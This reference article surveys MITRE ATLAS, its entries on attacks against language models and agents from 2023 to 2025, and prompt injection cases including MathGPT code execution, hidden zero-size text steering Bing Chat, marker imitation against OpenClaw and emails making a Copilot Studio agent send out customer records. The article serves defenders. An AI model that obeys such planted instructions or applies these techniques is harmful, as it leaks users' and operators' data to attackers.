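# MITRE ATLAS techniques for attacks on large language models and AI agents, 2023 to 2025

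## What ATLAS records and how language-model assistants work

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of ways people attack AI systems. Its publisher, MITRE, is an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. Each kind of attack has a name, a number and a short description, so that teams testing and defending chatbots at different companies can be sure they mean the same thing.

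Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) introduced the first version, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft released with MITRE and with contributions from 11 organisations, among them IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. The ATLAS website opened in June 2021 with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, by the count of MITRE (2021). Five years later the training company behind EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counted 178 techniques and 68 case studies. (The 178 must include sub-techniques, since the numbering of the techniques proper had only reached 115.)

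MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. In a November 2023 leaflet, MITRE (2023) said that ATLAS is based on observed attacks on real systems and on "realistic demonstrations" by security groups and red teams, which attack systems to find their weak points before someone else does.

### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

Anyone can download the whole catalogue as a single structured text file from MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, the repository behind the website. The July 2026 edition, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, each of which is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, including initial access (getting in), execution (making the system run something of the attacker's choosing), persistence (staying in after a restart or a changed password), privilege escalation (gaining more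 permissions) and exfiltration (getting stolen data out). The other two are specific to AI. They are gaining some level of access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on.

A technique is a way of reaching a tactic's goal. One example is LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). A large language model (LLM) produces text from the text it is given, and in prompt injection it follows text from an attacker as if it were an instruction. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique and has three more digits at the end of its number. AML.T0051 has three sub-techniques, called Direct, Indirect and Triggered. One technique can serve several goals. For example, MITRE links AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) to execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement (moving from one part of a victim's systems to another).

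Each record of a mitigation, or defence, lists the phase of a system's life in which it applies and whether it involves policy or engineering, but includes no measure of how well it works.

A case study describes one attack and has fields for the actor, the target, the date and sometimes who reported it. MITRE marks each one as an exercise or an incident. In an exercise, researchers carry out the attack. For example, a team at Palo Alto Networks trained a model similar to the company's own detector of malicious traffic, then adjusted its samples until they got past it. In an incident, real attackers carry out the attack, or someone finds it already under way. In one incident, two people in China fooled the facial recognition service of a Shanghai tax office, set up a shell company and collected $77 million through false invoices.

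The line between exercises and incidents is not always clear. Researchers sometimes run exercises against live commercial products, as a group at Berkeley did when it made Google Translate drop sentences and produce vulgar words. The incident label also does not always mean that a criminal was involved. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, left a private code repository open to anyone who registered an account. MITRE files this case as an incident, although the people who got in were researchers at the security firm spiderSilk.

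### The three maturity ratings

Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity rating, which grades the evidence that the technique works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team exercise, or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, has shown the technique to be effective.
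- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident.

The lowest level requires less than the 2023 leaflet did, since a laboratory result is enough. The highest level requires only one incident, so a technique rated "realized" may be common or may have been used only once. This matters because people use the rating to decide which techniques to worry about first. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents a website filter for that purpose, and MITRE (2026) used maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood when investigating attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The definitions don't really support these uses, because they grade how good the evidence is, and a technique that no attacker has yet been caught using could still be easy to carry out.

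### One record in full: AML.T0051.001

The sub-technique for indirect prompt injection is a typical entry. In the July 2026 edition it reads as follows, with the description in paraphrase.

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0051.001 | A sub-technique of AML.T0051 |
| Name | Indirect | In full, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Description | An attacker can place prompts in a separate channel that the LLM takes in, such as text or media from a database or website. The user may be unable to see them. The attacker may want a foothold in the system, or may be after the user. | What the attack is and what it is for |
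| References | None | No outside source cited in the entry |
| Created | 25 October 2023 | When the entry joined the catalogue |
| Modified | 27 May 2026 | The latest edit |
| Platforms | Generative AI, Agentic AI | The kinds of system at risk |
| Maturity | Demonstrated | Shown on a realistic system |
| Object type and UUID | Technique; a long code | For software that reads the file |
| Tactic (linked) | Execution | The attacker's goal |
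| Parent (linked) | AML.T0051 | The broader technique |

The last two rows come from a list of relationships elsewhere in the file, which also links mitigations and case studies to the entry. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the data, lists logging a model's inputs and outputs as one of the mitigations. The case studies it lists include a February 2026 exercise in which the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to take control of OpenClaw.

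The platforms field can take two other values, Predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) and Enterprise (ordinary company IT). In the maturity field, MITRE rates the parent technique and the Direct sub-technique as realized, but Indirect only as demonstrated. On ATLAS's evidence, real attackers had typed malicious prompts into a model themselves, but only researchers had planted prompts for a model to find. The Indirect rating may have been out of date by then.

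An entry's creation date doesn't show how old its text is, because MITRE can rewrite everything except that date and the entry's number. This entry seems to have changed little. An older copy, MITRE's *Indirect*, has the same three sentences, with a grammatical error that has since been corrected. Other entries have changed much more. AML.T0053, for example, also dates from October 2023, but MITRE called it LLM Plugin Compromise until September 2025, and its present text about agents is even more recent. MITRE must also have added the maturity ratings on 2023 entries later, because the field did not exist then. The creation date can also differ from the date an entry first became public. MITRE listed the Triggered form of prompt injection among its September 2025 additions, but the record gives its creation date as 4 November.

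### What goes into an assistant's context

Each time a language model answers, it uses only what it learned in training and a block of text, usually called the context, that ordinary software has just put together. The model itself retains nothing about the user between answers. The context holds little more than the conversation so far in a plain chatbot, but it has at least five parts in a workplace assistant.

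The system prompt comes first. It contains the operator's standing instructions, which the user usually doesn't see. It can set the assistant's role and tone, limit the subjects it discusses, and include rules such as never revealing a password. The user's message follows, along with earlier messages from the same conversation.

Retrieval augmented generation, or RAG, adds retrieved documents to the model's context. The operator first indexes a collection, such as a company's policies and project files. The index is often a vector database, which stores each passage as a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the software searches the index and pastes the best matches into the context. The model then answers using passages that were not in its training data.

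Memory is whatever the assistant keeps between conversations. MITRE counts saved preferences, summaries of past conversations and stored chat history as memory. The software loads some of it into the context of later conversations, so the assistant can keep giving short answers to someone who prefers them.

Tool results come last. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search, a calendar, an email account or a command shell. In 2023, tools were commonly called plugins. The model reads descriptions of the available tools in its context and writes a request in an agreed format, naming a tool and supplying the details. The surrounding software, not the model, carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. An agent is a model running in this kind of loop, taking several steps towards a goal before it stops. Many agents connect to their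 tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server offers a set of tools and their descriptions, and MITRE recommends it as one place to limit what each tool may do.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

All of this reaches the model as one sequence of text. Software that queries a database can send the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs a customer's name as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. Developers put markers in the text to show where the system prompt ends and the user's message or a document begins, and they train models to give more weight to some parts than to others. But the markers are also part of the sequence, and although models learn to follow them, no mechanism enforces them.

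An outsider who learns what the markers look like can try to imitate them. ATLAS has an entry for discovering them, AML.T0069.000. In the HiddenLayer exercise, the web page contained imitations of the control markers that OpenClaw relied on, which led the model to call a tool that ran commands without restriction.

Better markers between instructions and data would not solve the problem, because whether text is an instruction often depends on what the user wants. A user who asks an assistant to work through the to-do list in a file wants it to treat the file's contents as instructions, while a user who asks for a summary of the same file does not. The model has to infer from the rest of the context how to treat the text. It usually does this correctly, but a security control has to work even when someone is trying hard to make it fail.

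Cohesity, a data security vendor, says models "cannot reliably distinguish" the instructions of a developer or a user from those of an attacker who has tampered with a document. A vendor has an interest in making the problem sound bad, but MITRE's own list of defences rests on the same assumption. One mitigation is to instruct the model to treat outside content as untrusted data. This would be enough if models could dependably tell instructions from data, but MITRE adds that such instructions work best alongside separate checks on what goes in and out. MITRE also lists restricting the use of tools once untrusted data has entered the context, and validating the inputs and outputs of tools outside the agent.

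### A request to summarise unread email

Suppose an employee types "summarise my unread email" into an assistant that can access a mailbox, the web and the company's shared documents. Even when there is no attack, text from outside enters at five points.

1. The software assembles the first context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, some saved memory and the request. The operator wrote the system prompt and the employee wrote the request. The tool descriptions come from whoever runs the MCP server, which may be another company, and this is the first point of entry.
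2. The saved memory is the second, if the assistant has ever made notes on things it read. In OpenClaw, MITRE found, text scraped from the web, commands from the user and the output of third-party add-ons all went into memory in the same form, with no level of trust and no expiry date.
3. The model writes a tool call asking for unread messages. The software runs it and adds the results to the context: senders' names, subject lines, the bodies of five emails. This third point is the widest of them, since anyone who knows the employee's address can write here.
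4. One email asks whether a trip fits "the new travel policy". The assistant searches the shared documents and pastes in two passages. Colleagues probably wrote them, though one could come from a supplier's file that someone uploaded last year. This is the fourth.
5. Another email has little in it except a link. The assistant opens the page, and the text of a website joins the context. This is the fifth.
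6. The model writes the summary. Nothing new comes in, but the summary stays in the conversation, and the assistant may save part of it to memory, where it will be waiting at step 2 the next time.

Of everything the model has read by the end, the employee wrote four words.

MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* covers text that an attacker sends through an email or a shared document for an AI system to pick up later. One way the system can pick it up is through a rule that starts an agent automatically. For example, an assistant that summarises each email as it arrives goes through the same steps without a user prompting it.

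MITRE advises restricting tools once untrusted data is in the context, which would apply from step 3 at the latest. From then on, the assistant would have to ask for approval before searching the documents or opening the link, or else do neither. MITRE concedes that approvals take time and suggests matching them to the consequences of the action. Under that rule, the assistant could probably look up a travel policy without asking, but it would have to ask before sending a reply.

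## The releases of 2023 to 2025 and who contributed to them

Between October 2023 and December 2025, MITRE added attacks on language models and agents to ATLAS in several batches, with a long pause in 2024. Microsoft worked on the first batch. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, helped write two of the largest groups in 2025. Other entries came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense runs with member companies. Security firms and independent researchers supplied most of the case studies.

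The table below uses the creation dates in MITRE's July 2026 file. The file has no field for who proposed an entry, so the last column is based on announcements by MITRE and its partners.

| Creation date | Main entries | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | LLM Prompt Injection (Direct and Indirect), LLM Plugin Compromise, LLM Jailbreak, Extract LLM System Prompt, LLM Data Leakage | Microsoft |
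| 12 March 2025 | 8 techniques and 4 sub-techniques on RAG, prompts and system information | Zenity |
| 12 March 2025 | Discover LLM Hallucinations, Publish Hallucinated Entities, Erode Dataset Integrity | Secure AI, which announced them in September 2024 |
| 12 March 2025 | LLM Prompt Self-Replication, Discover AI Model Outputs | Unclear |
| 14 to 16 April 2025 | LLM Response Rendering, Drive-by Compromise and 5 others | Unclear |
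| 30 September 2025 | 7 techniques and 7 sub-techniques on agents | Zenity |
| 27 October to 5 November 2025 | The Lateral Movement tactic; 9 techniques and 2 sub-techniques, including Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | Probably Secure AI, at least in part |
| 25 November to 24 December 2025 | 7 techniques, including 3 on agents' tools | Probably Secure AI, at least in part |

Counts from this file can be lower than the number of entries MITRE originally released, because MITRE seems to have since withdrawn or merged some. For instance, the numbering skips AML.T0058 and AML.T0104.

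### October 2023, with Microsoft

MITRE (2023) announced the first batch on 6 November 2023 as joint work with Microsoft. Five of the new techniques describe attacks on a language model or on the systems it can reach. LLM Prompt Injection has Direct and Indirect forms. In LLM Plugin Compromise, attackers use a model to gain access to the services connected to it. In LLM Jailbreak, they make a model produce output that its safety training or filters should withhold. The other two are Extract LLM System Prompt and LLM Data Leakage, which covers leaks of private or proprietary information.

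On the same day, MITRE also borrowed the tactics Privilege Escalation and Credential Access (stealing account names and passwords) from ATT&CK, along with the techniques Phishing and Unsecured Credentials. These additions let the catalogue cover attacks that use a chatbot only to get into the rest of a company's systems. One new sub-technique covered attackers' use of a language model to write personalised phishing messages. Livesay (2023), in *MITRE updates threat framework to address generative AI, large language model vulnerabilities*, reported that the whole framework then had more than 50 tactics and techniques.

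The announcement was based on three case studies. Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp had made MathGPT, a website that answers maths questions by having a model write code, run code he chose. Mithril Security, a company, had altered an open model to state a false fact and uploaded it to a public site. Embrace the Red, a security researcher's blog, had shown that a web page could take over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and send the conversation to an attacker. MITRE called all three "incidents" in its press release but marks them as exercises in its own file. The MathGPT case had been in ATLAS since March 2023, so the catalogue had contained an example of prompt injection for almost eight months without an entry for the technique.

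It is hard to tell how much of this Microsoft wrote. MITRE didn't break down the contributions in its announcement, and it credited the wider ATLAS community, which then had well over 100 organisations, with feedback on the text. None of the evidence came from Microsoft's own testers. Microsoft was the target in a fourth case study from that October, in which Kai Greshake of Saarland University planted instructions in a web page that made Bing Chat collect its users' personal details. Microsoft therefore seems to have helped with drafting and judgement, and perhaps given the announcement some authority, while outsiders supplied the attacks.

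### The gap before March 2025

Almost 17 months separate this batch from the entries of March 2025. MITRE's list of updates shows releases in January, March and October 2024, but only three items in the current file have a 2024 date. One is a mitigation from January that advises operators to authenticate users before giving them access to a model in production. The other two are the tactic Command and Control (communicating with systems already under the attacker's control) and the technique Reverse Shell, in which a victim's machine opens a connection to the attacker and takes commands over it.

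Both entries are dated 11 April 2024, but the year looks like a mistake for 2025. The list has no release for April 2024, and Reverse Shell is number 0072, between an entry from March 2025 and one from April 2025.

It is less clear what the October release contained. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) announced four new techniques in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* on 30 September. Two concerned hallucinations, which are things a model invents, such as the name of a software package that doesn't exist. The other two concerned acquiring internet domains and damaging the integrity of databases. They also announced five mitigations for generative AI, including guardrails and logging, and a case study of ShadowRay, in which attackers spent seven months exploiting computing clusters that their owners had left open to the internet. In the July 2026 file, however, the hallucination entries,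 the five mitigations and the ShadowRay case all have creation dates between 12 and 14 March 2025.

Colter and colleagues wrote in the past tense, as if the entries were already in place. dogesec, which works with threat data in a standard format, also reproduces part of a version 4.7.0 of ATLAS dated 1 October 2024. The entries probably came out that autumn and MITRE redated them the following March, though the announcement may have come before the entries were added to the data.

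Either way, the gap for language models in general was about 11 months, shorter than it appears from the file. For prompt injection, plugins, retrieval and memory, it was the full 17 months, since there is no sign of a new entry on any of them in 2024.

A change in priorities partly explains this. In its November 2023 announcement, MITRE had said that the ATLAS community would now concentrate on sharing incidents and vulnerabilities, and Secure AI did much of that work in 2024. In September it opened a website where trusted contributors can report attacks on AI systems and receive anonymised reports from others. It also put ATLAS into STIX 2.1, a common format for threat data, so that security teams could load it alongside ATT&CK. There was no shortage of attacks to document, as MITRE later added case studies of at least five from 2024, on Google's Gemini, ChatGPT's memory, an email assistant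 with RAG, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI.

Some of the evidence about language models that Secure AI members contributed went to existing ATLAS entries. Verizon cited Pliny the Prompter, an X user who regularly posts jailbreaks for the latest models, as an example of LLM Jailbreak. Standard Chartered described how someone with access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) could remove its safety training.

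### March and April 2025

In October 2024, Zenity launched the GenAI Attacks Matrix, an open-source list based on ATLAS, to which anyone could add newer attacks. Zenity Labs announced in *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* that eight techniques and four sub-techniques from the matrix had been added to ATLAS.

Zenity traces these additions to a single demonstration from August 2024. Its researchers emailed a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details, it gave the attacker's account number and cited a file that looked legitimate. In its case study, MITRE prints the text of the email in six colours to show which technique each part corresponds to.

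Four of the eight techniques are about RAG: finding out which sources an assistant indexes, writing text for it to retrieve, getting that text into the index, and disguising part of a document as a separate search result. The others cover crafting prompts, hiding them, discovering how a system marks up its instructions, and making answers look trustworthy, for example with false citations.

The merger left some overlap. Zenity Labs counts four sub-techniques but names only three, and by elimination the fourth is System Prompt (AML.T0069.002). ATLAS had included Extract LLM System Prompt since 2023. The attacker does much the same thing in both, but in the July 2026 edition MITRE rates the newer entry as demonstrated and the older one only as feasible, so filtering the catalogue by maturity would return only one of them.

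Five more techniques have the same March date. Two are the hallucination entries from Secure AI. MITRE's case study for them credits the security companies Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security. An attacker asks a chatbot for software packages, notes any that don't exist, and publishes malicious ones under those names for other users to install. LLM Prompt Self-Replication came with a case study of Morris II, a worm that Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built to copy itself from one email assistant to another. The remaining two, on damaging datasets and on finding model outputs that users weren't supposed to see, also apply to systems without a language model.

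Seven techniques followed in mid-April, only two of which relate closely to assistants. In LLM Response Rendering, an assistant's answer includes an image whose web address sends private data to the attacker when the image loads on the user's screen. Drive-by Compromise covers harmful web pages that a user, or an agent working for a user, visits during normal browsing.

Five case studies from 22 April suggest where several of these entries came from. Embrace the Red had used the image trick against Google Bard. ReversingLabs, a security company, had found malicious models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in files so damaged that a scanner missed the harmful code. This matches the new entry Corrupt AI Model. The entry on discovering cloud services cites a report by Sysdig, another security company, on criminals who used stolen credentials to run up other people's AI bills.

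### September to December 2025

The agent entries arrived with version 5.0.0 of the data, which MITRE put at 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Zenity counts 14 new entries from its collaboration. (MITRE's own list has 15, because it includes the Triggered form of prompt injection.)

An attacker could use the 14 techniques more or less in sequence. Discover AI Agent Configuration covers finding out what data, tools and triggers an agent has. Several entries cover using the agent to collect documents and passwords, and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation covers sending them out through one of the agent's tools, such as email. AI Agent Context Poisoning and Modify AI Agent Configuration cover making lasting changes to the agent's memory, a conversation or the agent's settings.

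The same release introduced the maturity ratings and renamed LLM Plugin Compromise. It also added one case study, in which phishing pages used altered brand logos to get past an image classifier. Norton's researchers reported the incident.

The next group has creation dates from 27 October to 5 November. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, places version 5.1.0 in November and gives it 16 tactics, the sixteenth being Lateral Movement. In its description, MITRE singles out agents as useful to an intruder moving through a company because they commonly have more permissions than an ordinary user's account. The new techniques included planting prompts through email or shared documents, editing a user's chat history to hide an attacker's activity, and telling a model to wait for a later message before it acts.

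This group also brought ATLAS's first mitigations written specifically for agents. All six date from 29 October, a month after the main set of attacks on agents. They cover permissions for agents and their tools, human approval, limits on tools once untrusted data has arrived, and memory protection.

Six more techniques date from 25 November. They include stealing passwords through an agent's tools, tampering with the data those tools read, luring web-browsing agents into clicking on something harmful, and using a tool to destroy files. On 24 December MITRE added three incidents and a technique for malware that hides its communications in traffic to an AI service.

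These incidents are quite different from the exercises behind the agent entries. In one, spies controlled a hidden program on a victim's system through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface that developers use to build on its models. In another, malware that MITRE attributes to the Russian group APT28 used a language model to write its commands. Neither involved breaking into anyone's assistant. The third, a malware prototype called Skynet, contained a prompt injection meant to make AI malware scanners classify the file as harmless. Check Point, the security company that found Skynet, reported that the injection failed on the models it tested.

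### How contributions reach ATLAS

Secure AI is the most formal way to contribute to ATLAS. Colter and colleagues listed 15 partners in 2024, including Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. By May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter listed 16, ten of them also on the 2024 list. The new partners included Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Siemens. Partners suggest threats and defences from their own work. Intel, for example, pressed for the mitigation on logging.

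Cunningham and Dotter credit the project's latest phase with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The technique total probably includes entries that Zenity also counts. The July 2026 file has about 46 entries dated between September 2025 and April 2026, including the 14 that Zenity announced. Because of this likely overlap, the table credits the late 2025 groups to Secure AI only tentatively. The project also built new submission forms for outsiders and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

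Zenity is on neither list of members. It maintains its own matrix, which it was calling the AI Agents Attack Matrix by autumn 2025, and MITRE adapts parts of it. Zenity says the matrix combines its own research with other published work, so an ATLAS entry that came from Zenity may describe an attack someone else found first.

Outsiders can also submit case studies. Trend Micro, a security company, submitted AML.CS0028 after finding more than 8,000 container registries (stores of packaged software) exposed on the internet. Strangers could have uploaded files to 70% of them. By the company's count, MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020.

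The seven case studies on language models and agents that MITRE created on 7 November 2025 show work from outside MITRE most clearly. All seven are exercises. The last column gives the product maker's response where MITRE records one.

| Case study | Who carried it out | Target | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0035 | PromptArmor | Slack AI | None recorded |
| AML.CS0036 | Lumia Security | Desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot | Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational; Microsoft said the attack crossed no security boundary |
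| AML.CS0037 | Zenity | A customer service agent made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio | Microsoft fixed the issue |
| AML.CS0038 | Embrace the Red | Google Gemini | None recorded |
| AML.CS0039 | Cato Networks | Atlassian's MCP server and Jira Service Management | None recorded |
| AML.CS0040 | Embrace the Red | ChatGPT's memory | None recorded |
| AML.CS0041 | Pillar Security | The coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot | Cursor called it the user's responsibility; GitHub added a warning about hidden text |

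Five of the seven exercises come from five different security companies, and two come from one researcher's blog, Embrace the Red. None come from universities, AI developers or MITRE's own testers. The exercises also differ in how close their targets were to systems in real use. Zenity attacked a customer service agent that it had built itself, modelled on one made by the consultancy McKinsey, whereas the Embrace the Red exercises targeted the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

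### Whether security vendors shape the catalogue

One concern is that a company gains when a respected public catalogue lists the dangers its product addresses, and it may gain again when customers ask suppliers which of those entries they cover. Zenity sells protection for agents, and its announcement of the agent entries ends with an invitation to book a demo. Trend Micro described its case study as "both rare and highly impactful" in a post that also promotes its security platform.

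Vendors also supply most of the evidence. Of the 23 case studies that MITRE created in 2025, 16 come from companies that sell security products or services. These companies carried out nine of the 15 exercises and reported seven of the eight incidents. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported the other incident.

Much in the record supports the common view that vendors do the testing and publish it. MITRE's own red team is the actor in only one of the 45 case studies up to the end of 2025, an attack on a face identification service. Five of the seven November case studies came from vendors. Vendors also publish detailed accounts of their attacks, so the products' makers and rival researchers can check the work.

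Researchers with no product to sell have found similar weaknesses. Greshake's attack on Bing Chat came from a university. In early 2024, months before Zenity launched its matrix, Embrace the Red showed that a document could plant false memories in ChatGPT, so the entry on memory would belong in ATLAS even without Zenity's work.

MITRE's editing is a further check on what vendors claim. Trend Micro wrote that its case study came from "a real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE files it as an exercise and describes exposed registries and what an attacker could do with them. The exposure was real, but the case study identifies no attacker who had poisoned a model. MITRE also prints the objections of companies that dispute a finding, as it did with Lumia's. So vendors don't seem to have filled ATLAS with attacks that don't work.

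The worry about selection is harder to answer. Vendors study the products their customers use and the attacks their own tools might catch. A vendor with a ready-made list can also add many entries at once, as when one email to Copilot led to a dozen. The number of ATLAS entries on a subject therefore reflects where contributors have looked more than where attackers strike. Of the 26 entries that came through Zenity in March and September 2025, MITRE rated only two as realized by July 2026 and the other 24 as demonstrated. That doesn't make the 24 wrong, because victims may not notice or disclose such attacks. But 14 agent entries in one release are not in themselves a sign of a wave of attacks on agents.

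Two things could offset this bias. The first is Secure AI's membership, which includes banks, a hospital company and manufacturers. These members buy security products and have reason to care about the threats they face, but outsiders mostly can't see their influence on particular entries. The second is the incident-sharing website, which could bring in attacks that no vendor has chosen to write about. It had been open for more than a year by the end of 2025, yet all eight incidents that MITRE added that year cite reports that were already public. Anonymous reports may have influenced entries in ways the entries don't show, but none of those eight incidents depends on one.

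## Prompt injection

In its 2023 entry on prompt injection, AML.T0051, MITRE describes prompts that often make a model ignore part of its original instructions and follow the attacker's instead. The attacker may want a foothold for later steps, a way around the model's defences, or the ability to issue commands that only a trusted person should give. The effects can last a whole session because the injected text stays in the context.

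The entry has three forms, which differ in who writes the text and in what makes the model read it.

| Form | Who writes the text | How it reaches the context | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (AML.T0051.000) | The person using the model | As an ordinary message | Sending the message |
| Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Usually an outsider | Inside something the model reads as part of its work, such as a web page or a database record | Usually a request from an unsuspecting user |
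| Triggered (AML.T0051.002) | Usually an outsider | Often inside an email, ticket or file that is already in the victim's systems | A user's action or an event there, such as the arrival of an email |

An attacker can use direct, indirect or triggered prompt injection to gain a foothold in a system. Direct injection also lets people misuse the model itself, for example to produce harmful content, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Indirect and triggered injection may target the person using the model, who doesn't know that anything is wrong.

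*New Important Instructions* (Rehberger, 2023), a set of slides by the researcher behind the blog Embrace the Red, sorts prompt injection threats by attacker, who is the user in direct injection and a third party in indirect injection. The difference matters for defence because an operator can suspend a user who keeps attacking a chatbot, but in an indirect injection the account belongs to the victim, and the attacker may not have one.

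### Direct injection: MathGPT

The maths website MathGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3, which was bad at arithmetic but could write programs. The site had GPT-3 turn each visitor's question into Python code, then ran the code and displayed it alongside the answer.

In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp, who had read about typical injection prompts, tried various questions on MathGPT and came to suspect that the site ran whatever code GPT-3 produced. He tested this by telling the model to disregard its instructions and print a greeting, which it did. He then had it write code to list the server's environment variables, settings that a program reads from the machine it runs on. The site displayed them all, including the secret key that gave it access to GPT-3. With that key he could have used up the site's budget for the model. His last prompt asked for an endless calculation, and the site hung until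 the server was restarted.

The problem was partly that the model followed Stumpp's instructions and partly that the site let the code read the server's settings, which included a valuable key. After Stumpp reported the attack, the teams at MathGPT and at Streamlit, which hosted the site, replaced the key and filtered certain prompts. Such a filter blocks only particular wordings, so an attacker can try others. Running the code in an isolated environment without the key would have protected the key however the prompt was worded, and MITRE now lists this kind of isolation among its mitigations.

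### Indirect injection: Bing Chat

Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the web pages a user had open, if the user allowed it. Kai Greshake prepared a page containing instructions in a font of size zero, which made them invisible to a person viewing the page. The attack worked if the user chatted with Bing while the page was open, even if they didn't ask about the page or click on anything in it.

Bing Chat then began writing like a pirate and steered the conversation towards personal details such as the user's name. It encouraged the user to click a link whose address contained whatever the user had told it. Clicking would have sent those details to the attacker.

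The injection did not require the victim's cooperation, but the theft did, because the user had to answer the questions and then follow the link. MITRE therefore labels that step as phishing by a language model. The pirate persona made the takeover easy to see in a demonstration, but a malicious attacker would presumably have kept Bing's usual manner.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., February 2023) describes this kind of attack on applications with a built-in language model. Greshake and colleagues presented the work at the Black Hat security conference that August. In *Compromising LLMs*, Willison (2023) called the paper "the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks I've seen yet". By the end of that year, Rehberger had demonstrated injections through YouTube video transcripts as well as web pages. Any text that an assistant can open can carry an injection, so adding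 a feature to an assistant often adds a route for attack.

### Triggered injection: an agent that reads the inbox

The triggered form came two years later, and MITRE lists it for agents only. Its example is a June 2025 exercise by Zenity on a customer service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. When a customer wrote to the inbox it monitored, the agent looked up the customer's history, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that consultant the details.

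In the case study, the researchers started as outsiders who didn't know whether the target had an AI agent. They looked on its website for support addresses and sent emails to see whether the automatic replies looked AI-generated. They then emailed a prompt telling any agent that read it to send a reply to an address they chose. The reply showed that an agent was present, that incoming email activated it, that it could send email, and that it would follow a stranger's instructions. They used further emails to learn what data the agent could reach, and eventually got it to send them customer records.

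The main practical difference from Bing Chat is that nobody at the company had to prompt the agent. A user can close the window if an assistant starts talking like a pirate, but an agent that starts work when an email arrives may have nobody watching it. Requiring a person to approve risky actions therefore only helps if the operator has decided who that person is.

Since Microsoft's fix, the prompts from the exercise no longer work, but MITRE adds that others may still be effective.

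### Overlaps between the three forms

The three forms overlap. "Direct" and "indirect" describe how the text reaches the model, while "triggered" describes what activates it. An email to an agent that watches an inbox is both indirect and triggered, and MITRE's labels are inconsistent as a result. In a 2024 exercise on Google's Gemini, an email took effect when the user asked for a summary, and MITRE labels this indirect. In EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by the security company Aim, an email took effect when Copilot retrieved it in response to a user's query, and MITRE labels this triggered.

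The line between direct and indirect injection is also unclear. ATLAS labels as direct both Skynet, the malware prototype containing a message for AI scanners, and Pillar Security's exercise on coding assistants, in which the instructions were in a configuration file that developers downloaded. Neither attacker used the model the way Stumpp used MathGPT. Both cases look more like indirect injection by the definitions in the table, since the model read the text from a file.

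MITRE's classification of Skynet as direct injection bears on its maturity ratings, which are "realized" for direct injection and only "demonstrated" for indirect. Skynet is an incident, so it supports the higher rating for direct injection, even though its author never typed anything into a scanner. If MITRE had classified it as indirect injection, that technique would have an incident behind it too, though a weak one, because the injection failed on every model Check Point tried. Anyone who concludes from the ratings that planted text is a smaller worry than typed text is relying partly on how MITRE classified this one piece of malware.

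### The entries for separate stages

The 2023 entry covers the moment when a model follows the injected text, but has little on how an attacker prepares the text, delivers it or keeps it from being noticed. Six entries from 2025 cover those stages. The table lists the tactics that MITRE assigns to the entries in its case studies. Resource development means preparing what an attack will need, and defence evasion means avoiding detection or controls.

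| Entry | Created | Tactic | Maturity | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | 12 March 2025 | Resource development | Realized | Writing and testing the text beforehand |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | 12 March 2025 | Defence evasion | Demonstrated | Hiding it from people and filters |
| Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) | 16 April 2025 | Initial access | Demonstrated | Delivering it through a web page |
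| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | 29 October 2025 | Initial access, persistence | Demonstrated | Delivering it through email, shared files or a help desk |
| Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094) | 4 November 2025 | Defence evasion | Demonstrated | Having the model wait before it acts |
| AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) | 25 November 2025 | Execution | Demonstrated | Luring an agent that operates a computer |

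The split is useful because defenders have different options at each stage. A company can't see an attacker drafting a prompt, but it can decide who may open a ticket, what an assistant may do after reading one, and whether to remove hidden text before it reaches the model.

#### Crafting and hiding the text

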